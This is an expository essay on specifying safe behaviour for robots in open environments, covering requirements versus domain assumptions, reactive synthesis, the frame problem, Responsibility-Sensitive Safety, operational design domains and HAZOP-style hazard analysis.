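# Specifying Safe Robot Behaviour in Open Environments and Eliciting Requirements from Experts

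## What a robot specification is and what it means for one to be complete

A robot specification states how a robot must behave, exactly enough that engineers can build the robot from it and testers can check the result against it. Industrial robots mostly work in cells that people have arranged around them, so their specifications can be fairly short. Robots in homes, hospitals and streets have to cope with whatever they encounter. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022), a roadmap from a British research programme on autonomous systems, describes specifying requirements for such machines as still more a craft than a science.

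The running example is a home-care robot in the flat of an older woman who lives alone. It brings her meals and medicine, helps her dress, and can phone for help if she falls.

Nobody can list everything that might happen in that flat, but somebody has to decide when the description of the robot's behaviour is finished. Understanding what "finished" could mean requires separating statements that requirements documents usually mix together.

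### Wishes, facts and behaviour

A *requirement* states what people want to be true in the world when the robot is in use, for example that the woman gets help soon after a fall. This requirement deliberately describes what happens to the woman and does not mention the robot. A *domain assumption* states something about the environment that people take to hold whatever the robot does, such as that the telephone network carries calls and the neighbour picks up. A *specification* states how the robot must behave, in terms of what it can sense and do, so that the requirements hold. For example, if the camera shows someone lying on the floor and she does not answer a question, the robot must dial the neighbour's number. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of definitions for students, takes this vocabulary from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which Pamela Zave and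 Michael Jackson published in 1997.

Getting from a requirement to a specification takes more reasoning than one might expect. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) worked through a small case in full, the software for a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying or, more exactly, that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The computer cannot bring this about directly. It receives a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, but not when somebody enters, and it cannot make anyone pay. It can only lock and unlock the barrier.

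So the argument has to go through facts about the mechanism. Every entry needs a push before it, so entries never run ahead of pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. It is therefore enough for the computer to keep pushes from running ahead of coins:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left half is a property of the turnstile, and the right half is what the computer must do. Once the visitors have used up the coins, the computer must also lock the barrier before anyone pushes again. The turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. Without the damper, the same software could meet its specification and still let people in free.

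The zoo also wanted everyone who pays to be able to enter. No machine can meet that requirement if it is taken literally, because a police cordon or the people ahead in the queue might stop a visitor who has paid. Jackson and Zave therefore weakened it to require only that the machine not prevent visitors who have paid from entering. The resulting specification mentions only events that the machine can detect, constrains only events that it controls, and never depends on the future. Jackson wrote elsewhere that the aim is for the programmer to be able to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

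In symbols, with K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the relation is

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entail", so R holds in every situation where K and S both hold. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) also requires K and S to be consistent with each other. Contradictory statements entail anything, so without this condition every self-contradictory specification would count as a solution.

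This gives requirements work an end point. Zave has written that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what successful completion means. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) attributes to Zave and Jackson a version in which the work is complete once engineers have found a suitable K and S, and what remains is largely the technical matter of implementing S. The entailment only relates written statements to one another, so to judge whether K and S are suitable, somebody must also compare the statements with the world by other means.

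### The robot and the wall

The gap between the statements and the world is easiest to see when a computer does the reasoning. In *reactive synthesis*, a program takes assumptions and goals written in a logical notation and either constructs a controller that is certain to meet the goals or reports that none exists. People who work on synthesis usually call the assumptions and goals together "the specification", but here the word keeps its narrower sense. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The environment may make any move that the assumptions do not forbid, and the controller has to win against all of them.

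Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose only requirement is that it never hits a wall. Without any assumptions about how walls behave, the environment is allowed to slide one into the robot. No controller can prevent that collision, so the tool correctly reports that there is no solution. Adding "walls do not move" to K makes a solution possible without changing the robot.

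A person with the same instruction would never have thought of moving walls. People fill such gaps with common sense without noticing, but a synthesis tool has only what people have typed in. *INPROVF* (2025), which concerns the repair of robot controllers, includes an even plainer example of a fact that the formulas must state, which is that one object cannot be in two places at once. Such omissions are routine, and according to Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, incomplete assumptions about the environment are a common reason for a tool to find no solution. Their algorithm computes an assumption, as weak as possible, under which a solution exists. This is useful, but somebody who has been to the warehouse in question still has to judge whether the assumption is true there.

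If the warehouse has a partition on rails, the assumption "walls do not move" is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The robot may not crash, and the proof is still valid, but it covers only warehouses with fixed walls. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe an assumption that fails while the robot is running. A robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle, which stands in a walkway. The user has supplied the assumption that the obstacle stays put, so the controller sends the robot through the aisle instead. Before the robot has left the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle. When Meng and Kress-Gazit relaxed the assumption to allow for this move, no controller could do the task with the robot's existing skills, so they had to add a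 new skill that takes the robot through the walkway. Weakening K makes it more likely to be true, but it also makes a suitable robot harder to build.

### Three ways to fall short

A specification effort can go wrong at each of the three letters. *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) illustrates two of these with a Lego forklift from the authors' laboratory that carries cargo between stations under a synthesized controller.

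**A wish is missing from R.** Controllers from early versions of the forklift's specification destroyed the lifting mechanism because they issued the command to lift when the fork was already up. The specification allowed this because Maoz and Ringert had forgotten to write a constraint against it, and the tool had no other way to take the danger into account. They remark that anyone writing ordinary program code for the fork would have understood the danger.

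**K is false or incomplete.** *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), an earlier account of the forklift, reports that the developers had assumed that turning the robot would clear its distance sensor. This is false in a corner, where a quarter turn leaves the robot facing another wall. A weaker assumption, that the sensor would eventually clear after a turn, would have handled corners but was still too strong. Under it, the forklift turned once after meeting an obstacle, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear. By 2018 the assumption included an exception for when the robot stops or drives straight ahead. These revisions concerned only one sensor on a toy robot. The forklift's specification began as five informal requirements, none of them about the environment, and ended with 12 guarantees and 9 assumptions.

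**S is too weak to entail R.** Suppose the zoo's programmers had specified only that the computer locks the barrier *eventually* after the last paid entry. A second visitor could push through before it locked, and entries would exceed coins.

Trying to prove the entailment exposes only a weak specification. The proof of the zoo's requirement fails at the word "eventually", and a checking tool can produce a sequence of events that violates the requirement. A wish missing from R doesn't make the proof fail, because whatever entails all of R also entails any part of it. Adding assumptions to K doesn't make it fail either, because everything that followed before still follows. A team that badly wants a proof can therefore get one by removing wishes from R or adding assumptions to K, and may do so without noticing.

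A *missing* assumption differs slightly from a false one. If the proof depends on it, the entailment fails, as it did with the walls, and the failure looks just like that of a weak specification. The tool can show that K and S do not suffice for R, but not whether the engineers should demand more of the robot or assume more about the building. If the missing fact contradicts something already in K, as the existence of corners does, then K is false but the proof still goes through. Assumptions are therefore worth writing down even when they look silly, because, as *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) points out, the people who own the sensors and actuators can then check them.

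Software can detect one kind of bad assumption, namely one that a controller can make false. Maoz and Ringert considered adding to K that the forklift always eventually finds a station. Combined with the assumption that stations do not vanish while the robot stands still, this lets the controller stop the robot forever away from any station. The assumption about finding stations then becomes false, so the controller no longer has to meet a guarantee that depends on it, and it can satisfy the specification without moving the cargo. By the definition above, "the robot always finds a station" is not a proper domain assumption, because whether it holds depends on what the robot does. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe an automatic check for assumptions that a controller could force to be false. They also found that some specifications of how a robot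 may retry failed actions produced controllers that passed synthesis but could still enter cycles from which they could not reach the goal. Their software therefore checks each controller for such cycles and blocks faulty ones before they run on a robot.

### What one may leave out

A specification can leave out detail that its purpose does not need, which is called *abstraction*. The forklift's sensor measures distances up to 255 centimetres in steps of one centimetre, but the specification has only two values, "close" for anything under 20 centimetres and "far" for the rest. None of the forklift's requirements depends on the difference between 60 centimetres and 61, and the effort of synthesis rises so steeply with the number of possible states that finer detail could make it impractical. Jackson and Zave likewise ignored the time a signal takes to travel along the turnstile's wire.

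Leaving out how long the forklift takes to reverse, by contrast, makes the analysis wrong. The formulas refer to successive steps of the controller, each lasting some milliseconds, whereas the time needed to back away from a load varies. An analysis that treated one step of reversing as enough to free the fork would approve a turn with the fork still in the cargo. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a patient's body, for which an incomplete specification led to a false positive in verification. The analysts needed a "much more complex" specification to remove it. False negatives are also possible, and I would not expect anyone to look for a fault that the analysis has ruled out.

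How much a description can leave out depends on its purpose. A rough one is enough to find ambiguities early and with little effort, but a proof needs every detail that could change its result. One can test an omission by putting the detail back and checking whether any conclusion changes, though this covers only the requirements already listed. The 20-centimetre threshold, for example, is harmless until someone adds a requirement that the forklift set its load down exactly against a shelf.

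### Complete with respect to what

Engineers can establish *relative completeness*, which means that the specification covers everything on a stated list of hazards, sensor inputs or goals. An inspector can check each item, but this cannot establish that the specification covers everything that matters, because the list may omit something. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) state that specifications can never cover the full behaviour of a physical system in the world, so any guarantee holds only with respect to a given specification.

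The two claims differ most in an *open environment*, a setting whose objects, people and events nobody can list completely in advance, however diligently they try. The woman's flat is one. A visiting grandchild may leave toys on the floor, or a new carer may move the furniture.

Wishes are also left out because of *tacit knowledge*, which people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words. An experienced carer may notice that the woman is unsteady this morning without being able to say how. Tacit knowledge is common in medicine. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that medical practitioners have not historically codified their expertise, which makes it hard to list what a diagnostic system should do. Asking experts for their requirements therefore captures only part of what they know. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, a 1995 study by Berry showed that projects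 need people ignorant of the field as well as experts in it, because supposedly stupid questions reveal the experts' tacit assumptions.

*Trustworthiness* is whether a system deserves reliance, and *trust* is whether people rely on it. Either can exist without the other. The woman may rely on a robot that would dial a dead number, or refuse one that has never made a mistake. A sound entailment, with a true K and an R that contains what matters, is evidence of trustworthiness, but she will never read it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that a robot has to be safe and also be perceived as safe, which may require a considerable safety margin. A robot arm that always stops two centimetres from her face may meet its specification, but she would be right not to accept that behaviour.

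## Why every specification for an open environment leaves something out

Once somebody has thought of toys on the floor, adding them to a specification is easy. But logicians, lawyers, economists and engineers have all found reasons to doubt that a large enough team with enough time could think of everything in the woman's flat. Some of these reasons show only that completeness would cost more than anyone will pay, while stronger ones would hold even for a team with an unlimited budget.

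### Counting scenes

Suppose the engineers describe each scene in the flat by thirty yes/no features, such as whether the floor is wet, whether a child is present and whether the robot is carrying something hot. That gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. A simulator running one per second would need 34 years to test them all, and a thirty-first feature would double the time.

Testers often reduce the work by testing only pairs of features, in the hope that most faults need no more than two conditions to show up. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible cases (both present, both absent, or either one alone), which makes 1,740 cases to cover. Each scene covers one case for every pair, and eight well-chosen scenes cover them all. In the first scene, all the features are absent. In the other seven, each feature appears in a different set of four scenes, which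 is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four scenes out of seven. Any two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so each pair of features appears together somewhere, and because the sets differ, each feature also appears somewhere without the other.

Covering only pairs of features requires far fewer cases, but it gives no assurance about combinations of three. The cases can include every pairing of a wet floor, a hot drink in the gripper and a child underfoot without ever including all three together. Covering every combination of three features takes 32,480 cases and could still miss dangers that need four conditions.

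This argument shows only how much work it takes to go through scenes one at a time. A single sentence that limits the robot's indoor speed applies to all billion scenes. Lists of scenes also have a weakness that making them longer does not fix. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that passing the listed driving scenarios is weak evidence that a car will handle similar ones, especially if developers have tuned it to pass. People also chose the thirty features, so a team that tested all billion combinations would have relative completeness over those features but would know nothing about a danger that depends on a feature they left out.

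### What an action changes and what it depends on

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the robot has handled lamps and glassware many times before and keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, moving the lamp can pull the pitcher onto the floor.

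The *frame problem* concerns how to specify what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In classical logic, the statement that moving a lamp changes its position does not entail that the lamp keeps its colour, or that the table stays where it was. The specification's writer has to add a sentence for each thing that does not change. M actions and N properties require almost M × N sentences, so a robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 50,000. The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, this default was difficult to make precise because classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, but logicians have now more or less solved this narrow problem, which dates from 1969.

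The default fails with the lamp because by default the pitcher stays put. The encyclopedia has a milder example, in which a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is, but not of where the spoon in the cup is. To catch such exceptions, the robot would have to check the facts relevant to the action without going through everything it knows. Which facts are relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup can now be filled, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare. A rule for picking out the relevant facts in each context requires a way to recognise the context, which again depends on picking out relevant facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an endless regress.

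A robot might not need to judge relevance perfectly, since people misjudge it too and manage well enough, but that doesn't tell the designer where the robot may stop checking. Nobody has shown that the regress cannot end, and the wider problem remains open. Robots that run on learned controllers have no logical sentences to maintain, and according to the encyclopedia, the logical problem does not arise in the daily work of researchers outside the symbolic tradition. But people still write the specifications for these robots in sentences and have to decide which side effects to mention.

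The *qualification problem* concerns what must be true beforehand for an action to succeed. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. For the lamp, the list might begin with a cool bulb, a free plug and nobody reading by the light. It could run to several pages and still omit "no pitcher on the cord".

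McCarthy's remedy was again a default. The boat can cross unless something prevents it, and the reasoner conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He called this conjecture *circumscription*. A new fact, such as a leak, can undo the conclusion that the boat is usable, which cannot happen with the entailment K, S ⊢ R. McCarthy noted that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles circumscription is a rule of conjecture. A robot that has not noticed the cord will conjecture that nothing prevents it from moving the lamp.

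A specification can either list a finite number of conditions that the robot can check, in which case somebody can always add another, or use the clause "unless something prevents it", which leaves nothing out. As McCarthy admitted, though, that clause read literally means only that a tool can be used unless it can't. The robot also has no sensor that detects "something". McCarthy did not prove that every finite list must fail, but spending more money on a list makes it longer without showing that it is complete.

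### Words that do not settle new cases

Many requirements reach engineers in ordinary language. Under Rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code, overtaking drivers should allow plenty of room and move back to the left "as soon as you can", but should not "cut in". The first instruction is a reason to move back early and the second is a reason to wait, and the rule gives no distance for "cut in". The right gap depends on the speeds, the road surface and whether the driver has just passed a lorry or a cyclist. Abeywickrama and colleagues use this rule to illustrate how hard driving is to specify. They point out that learners spend much of their training on special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether they interpret the rules in the same way.

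In the 1940s the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that ordinary words leave some possible cases undecided, however carefully people define them. He called this *open texture*. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates.

Engineers can replace "do not cut in" with "leave 30 metres", which a computer can check. That is much more than needed in a queue moving at walking pace, and may be too little on ice. A formula that accounts for speed and grip works better, until a case comes up that its designers did not consider. Each refinement is a decision about what the rule means. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, but they describe that duty as resting on social norms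 that change over time and become clearer as courts rule on past accidents. If no court or community has judged a case, there may not yet be a right answer for the specification to include.

Engineers could not fix this even with an unlimited budget, because they would need judgements that nobody has made yet. The argument applies only to requirements written in open-textured words. "Never press with more than 50 newtons" is definite, but the woman wanted the robot not to be rough with her, and the 50-newton limit is someone's interpretation of "rough".

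### People who may do anything

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it. In their example, a car on a busy motorway is surrounded by other cars, and whatever it does, one of them can steer into it. A rule against getting into that position would in effect keep the car parked.

This is a simple impossibility result. It resembles the warehouse with the sliding wall, except that an inspector can check whether a wall is fixed but not what a visitor will do next. If the home-care robot carrying soup down the hall must allow for a guest stepping backwards at any moment and at any speed, it cannot use the hall while there are guests.

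A specification must assume something about how people behave. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car has followed this advice depends partly on what the other driver was going to do. The researchers warn that different assumptions about other drivers can lead to qualitatively different driving. Once engineers choose their assumptions, the gap moves from the specification (S) to the assumptions about the world (K), where a proof will not expose it.

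### Contracts with gaps

Employers face a similar difficulty with human workers. A *complete contingent contract* would fix the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) report that economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as routinely impossible to write. A contract to buy 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it probably does not require the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

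The parties to a contract leave gaps for several reasons. They fail to foresee a situation, working out a clause for it would cost more than the clause is worth, or no court could verify the condition. They also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate, or let a judge decide, than commit now. Most of these reasons also apply to robots. Engineers overlook situations, run out of budget, want behaviour that no current method can teach a robot, and plan to issue updates. Apart from what nobody can foresee or verify, the reasons for leaving gaps are about cost, and the deliberate gaps may even be the best choice available.

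Filling a gap in a specification can also make behaviour worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the economists' example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Creative problem-solving is harder to measure, so the teachers put their effort into test preparation, and a fixed salary may be better for the pupils. Similarly, a home-care robot with a precise target for serving lunch on time but only a vague one for patience may rush the woman while she gets dressed.

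Contracts between people also leave things out, but law and custom supply *implied terms* that fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The robot gets rewards for boxes and no penalty for breakages, so it walks through the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would go round it, because she can work out the implied terms for herself. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job or her reputation, have to pay for the damage, or simply feel ashamed.

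The robot has no such background to consult and nothing of its own to lose. Adding the rule "never break a vase" does not solve the problem. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that robots should learn to predict what the community around them would condemn, and they conjecture that any robust solution will need something like this. Language models now supply some of this common sense.

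A human carer can manage with one page of instructions, even though that page leaves out far more than any robot's specification does. So a gap in the instructions is dangerous mainly when whoever follows them has no sensible way to fill it.

### The gap between intention and specification

Engineers who assess self-driving cars call this difficulty the *semantic gap*. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the gap between the function people intend and the function they specify. It arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than what they explicitly specify. The paper attributes the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of both the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. These causes also make it harder to say who should be held responsible for an accident.

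The specification of an ordinary car does not cover what to do when a ball rolls into the road, because the driver deals with that. Drivers have filled such gaps for more than a century. When engineers remove the driver, the specification has to cover everything the driver used to handle, including cases where no completely safe option exists.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem of incomplete specification. A network can learn from examples what nobody can write down, but somebody must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, and that behaviour can be erratic. In their illustration, a network gives an 83% probability that part of an image shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability drops to 26%, and the network rates a road sign as more likely.

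Developers can narrow the gap by restricting where and how the machine operates. They might keep a car to certain stretches of motorway in good weather and forbid it to overtake, though this makes the car less useful. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton adds that restrictions also create risks. A car that may drive only in certain light has to measure the light continuously, and it will hand control back to its driver more often, which is also risky. Progress since then has been gradual. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) proposes extensions to conventional safety methods that "may go some way" to reducing the gaps in assurance.

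### A few rules for every case

These arguments all seem to assume that a specification must handle each situation separately, but a few general constraints might cover situations that nobody listed. The best-developed attempt is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues devised at the company Mobileye. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". Roughly, a car cuts in recklessly if it moves sideways towards another car when the gap along the road is already too short. It must then stop moving sideways.

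For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

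Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at 1 second, a at 2 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². The rear car may need 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the safe gap is 56.5 metres. If the gap falls below that, the rear car must brake as described once its response time is over. The proof that it never hits the front car relies on the gap becoming unsafe before any collision. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the required braking.

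The formula does not include the reason the front car brakes, so the guarantee is the same whether the cause is a dog, a mattress or something else nobody wrote down. The rules also avoid the counting problem. A car works out its response to each other car separately and obeys the strictest limit, so it never has to consider combinations of cars. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions.

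The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and a gap of 56.5 metres may be 5 metres too short. If it hits a parked lorry and stops instantly, the gap may be 25 metres too short. Setting b_max to infinity would cover that case, but the car would then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values. The rear car must also be able to brake at b_min, which it may not manage on ice. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, makes explicit that safety here means only avoiding collisions, so a car can block an ambulance without breaking any of these rules, as long as it doesn't touch it.

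General rules thus replace an endless list of situations with a short list of assumptions. This works very well where the physics is as simple as braking, but it is harder in homes. A robot can obey the general rule "Keep the arm ten centimetres from glassware" and still move a cord that pulls a pitcher down. "Do not make anything fall" covers the cord too, but the robot can obey it only if it notices the cord and predicts the pull. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials in which a four-legged robot worked out from camera images where it should not go. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

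### Only the worst harms

Another reply is that nobody needs a complete specification. If the robot puts the woman's cup on the wrong shelf, she can tell it so the next day. The specification needs to be complete about harms such as burns, crushed fingers, wrong medicine and a fall that nobody hears about, and a team could agree on a list of these in an afternoon. Tsai and colleagues take a similar view. Their *open-world safety* requires a robot to keep to its stated protections in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot do its assigned job.

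This greatly weakens the arguments from cost, because R becomes short and the team can spend its effort on a few items. But a few harms can still have many causes. Water on the kitchen floor is trivial until the woman crosses it in her socks, so sorting events into minor and severe means tracing their consequences, which brings back the frame problem. The robot also can't protect her simply by giving up whenever it is unsure. If it abandons a job while holding a full container, it still has to put the container down safely, as Tsai and colleagues point out.

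They also limit their claim to cases where faulty task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism and the robot has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. With the lamp, the robot may lack information. If it cannot see whether the cord runs through the pitcher's handle, they want it to look from another side or ask the user before moving the lamp.

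## Defining where the robot will work and finding the hazards there

A train that catches fire in a tunnel should stop if there is an evacuation exit, so that the passengers can get out, and otherwise keep moving until it reaches the open. Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues use this example in *An Environment-Driven Ontological Approach to Requirements Elicitation for Safety-Critical Systems* to show how much a safety requirement depends on the surroundings. A train that must stop needs independent brakes, while one that must keep moving needs independent motors, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the tunnels have exits.

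Engineers have to describe where a robot will work before they can specify much of its behaviour. They also have to find the *hazards*, which are states or events involving the robot that can lead to harm. The two tasks depend on each other, because the hazards determine which details of a place are worth describing.

### The operating context

The car industry calls its description of the environment the *operational design domain*. ISO 34501, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including restrictions on the surroundings, place and time of day.

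Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of the term in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One covers everything a car can meet on the road, and another covers only the conditions in which it can operate safely. An icy bend on the car's route falls within the first definition but perhaps not the second. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain properly.

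Some machines also change their surroundings as they work. Mowing or ploughing alters the field, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) gives this as one reason why definitions written for cars do not suit farm machines. The home-care robot changes the flat whenever it puts down a tray.

Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York describe the operating context in three parts. The *operational domain model* covers the surroundings and the hours of work, the *autonomous capabilities* are what the robot can do by itself, and the *operating scenarios* are the sequences of actions and events in which it uses those capabilities. Their example of an airport shuttle shows why engineers need all three. If the shuttle's front lidar (a laser range sensor) fails, the danger depends on what other sensors it has, whether it is about to reach a pedestrian crossing, and whether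 it is raining.

Osborne and Hawkins reject starting the domain model with a list of every object the robot might meet. The list would take a lot of work, since for people alone it would include height, build, age, the colour of their clothes and whether they wear a hat. Each entry also tends to turn into a requirement. If the list distinguishes hats, somebody will ask for a robot that recognises them, then choose sensors and collect training data for that purpose, before anyone knows whether hats have anything to do with safety. To keep its distance from a person, the robot only has to detect that something is there.

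Engineers begin with a few broad headings, such as moving objects and fixed objects, and add detail when a safety analysis requires it. For example, "moisture" stays a single entry until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. The relevant hazard may then be a slippery floor or a wet lens, and the robot may never need to know whether it is raining.

### A parcel robot in an office

Osborne and Hawkins tried this on a robot that carries small parcels around an office building. The work follows a spiral in which the engineers make some design decisions, update the description of the context, analyse its safety and write requirements, which lead to new design decisions.

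The first round started from a concept that described the robot's capabilities only as "sense, understand, decide, act". The domain model contained rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with walls, floors and doors. The robot would work during office hours and keep out of stairways and toilets. A safety analysis of this sketch already produced useful requirements. The robot had to keep a minimum distance from things, detect moving objects within a set range, and detect certain fixed objects that are hard for sensors to detect.

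In the second round the engineers chose the sensors and added details that now mattered, including the brightness and angle of the light and three awkward objects (a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container). Laboratory tests in different lighting showed that no single sensor could detect all three objects in every condition. In the dark, the robot needed both its lidar and a second sensor that produces a cloud of measured points. A broken lidar could therefore take the robot outside its context, so the engineers began the third round by deciding to monitor the health of the equipment.

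The analysis also identified conditions in which the robot could keep working under restrictions, which Osborne and Hawkins call the *reduced operational domain model*. In their example, the lamps fail and the light drops to 11 lux or less, which is very dim for an office. The robot can slow down and rely on its infrared camera, but if that fails too, it is effectively blind. It therefore has to monitor the light, the lamps and the camera, and check that it has slowed down. Passing clouds could make the light level fluctuate around 11 lux, so the threshold for speeding up again should be higher than the one for slowing down.

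The spiral keeps the domain model small, but the scenarios still multiply. For the single task of following a planned path, Osborne and Hawkins list twelve complications joined by "and/or", including a blind corner, a door and a flat battery. These can combine in 4,095 ways. Osborne and Hawkins drew flow charts to keep track of the scenarios.

A more serious worry is that a team doing a safety analysis can add detail only about things that occur to someone. The team included the transparent container in the model because people knew that sensors struggle with such objects. If nobody had known this, the team might have left "fixed objects" as a single heading, and the analysis would have looked finished. Osborne and Hawkins have applied the approach to only one robot and say it needs further trials.

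### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a working camera cannot see a glass door. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the parcel robot, the four resulting quadrants might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cardboard box in a bright corridor | A transparent container in the dark when the lidar has failed |
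| **Unknown** | Harmless situations that nobody has considered | Harmful situations that nobody has considered |

One can give examples for the bottom row only with hindsight. Before anyone thought of transparent containers, they belonged in the bottom right.

Analysis and testing move scenarios from the bottom row to the top. Changing the design or restricting the context then moves known scenarios from right to left. The parcel robot's ban on stairways does this if something keeps the robot away from the stairs. "The robot never meets stairs" is a domain assumption if the building's managers guarantee it with a gate, and part of the specification if the robot's software has to ensure it.

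The diagram does not show how much remains in the bottom right, which has to be estimated statistically. The diagram also depends on whose knowledge counts. A cleaner may know that someone props the glass door open on Fridays, while the developers do not.

### Guide words on diagrams of the interaction

Machine builders usually follow the hazard analysis procedure in the standard ISO 12100, but *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes it as too generic for robots' particular problems. Researchers have therefore adapted methods from other industries. The best known is HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", which chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team combines each parameter of the plant, such as temperature or flow, with *guide words* such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "reverse" and "flow", the team considers what would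 happen if the product ran backwards through the pipe.

A robot that helps people has no obvious list of parameters. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each use of the robot, write down what must be true before, during and after it. Then draw the messages that pass between person and robot, including physical ones such as a push on a handle.
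2. Combine each condition and each message with the guide words that apply to it.
3. For every combination that makes sense, record the effect on the person, its severity, the possible causes and a recommendation.
4. Collect the hazards, the recommendations and the hypotheses made along the way, which experts must then confirm.

One of Guiochet's robots is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. Standing up has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, so there are 54 combinations to consider. One condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and then down. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition describes a robot that starts lifting with too little charge. It stops halfway, and the patient may lose her balance and fall. The possible causes are a fault or an error in the specification. The recommendation is to measure the greatest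 power consumption in advance and to use the lowest plausible estimate of the remaining charge.

According to the University of York's *Defining safety requirements*, understanding how hazards may arise largely determines the high-level safety requirements, which then need refining. In the battery row, for example, the high-level requirement is that the patient does not fall because the robot runs out of power. The refined specification is that the robot starts lifting only if the low estimate of its charge exceeds the greatest measured consumption. This is sufficient only if the measurements cover the heaviest patient, a domain assumption that somebody in the care home can check.

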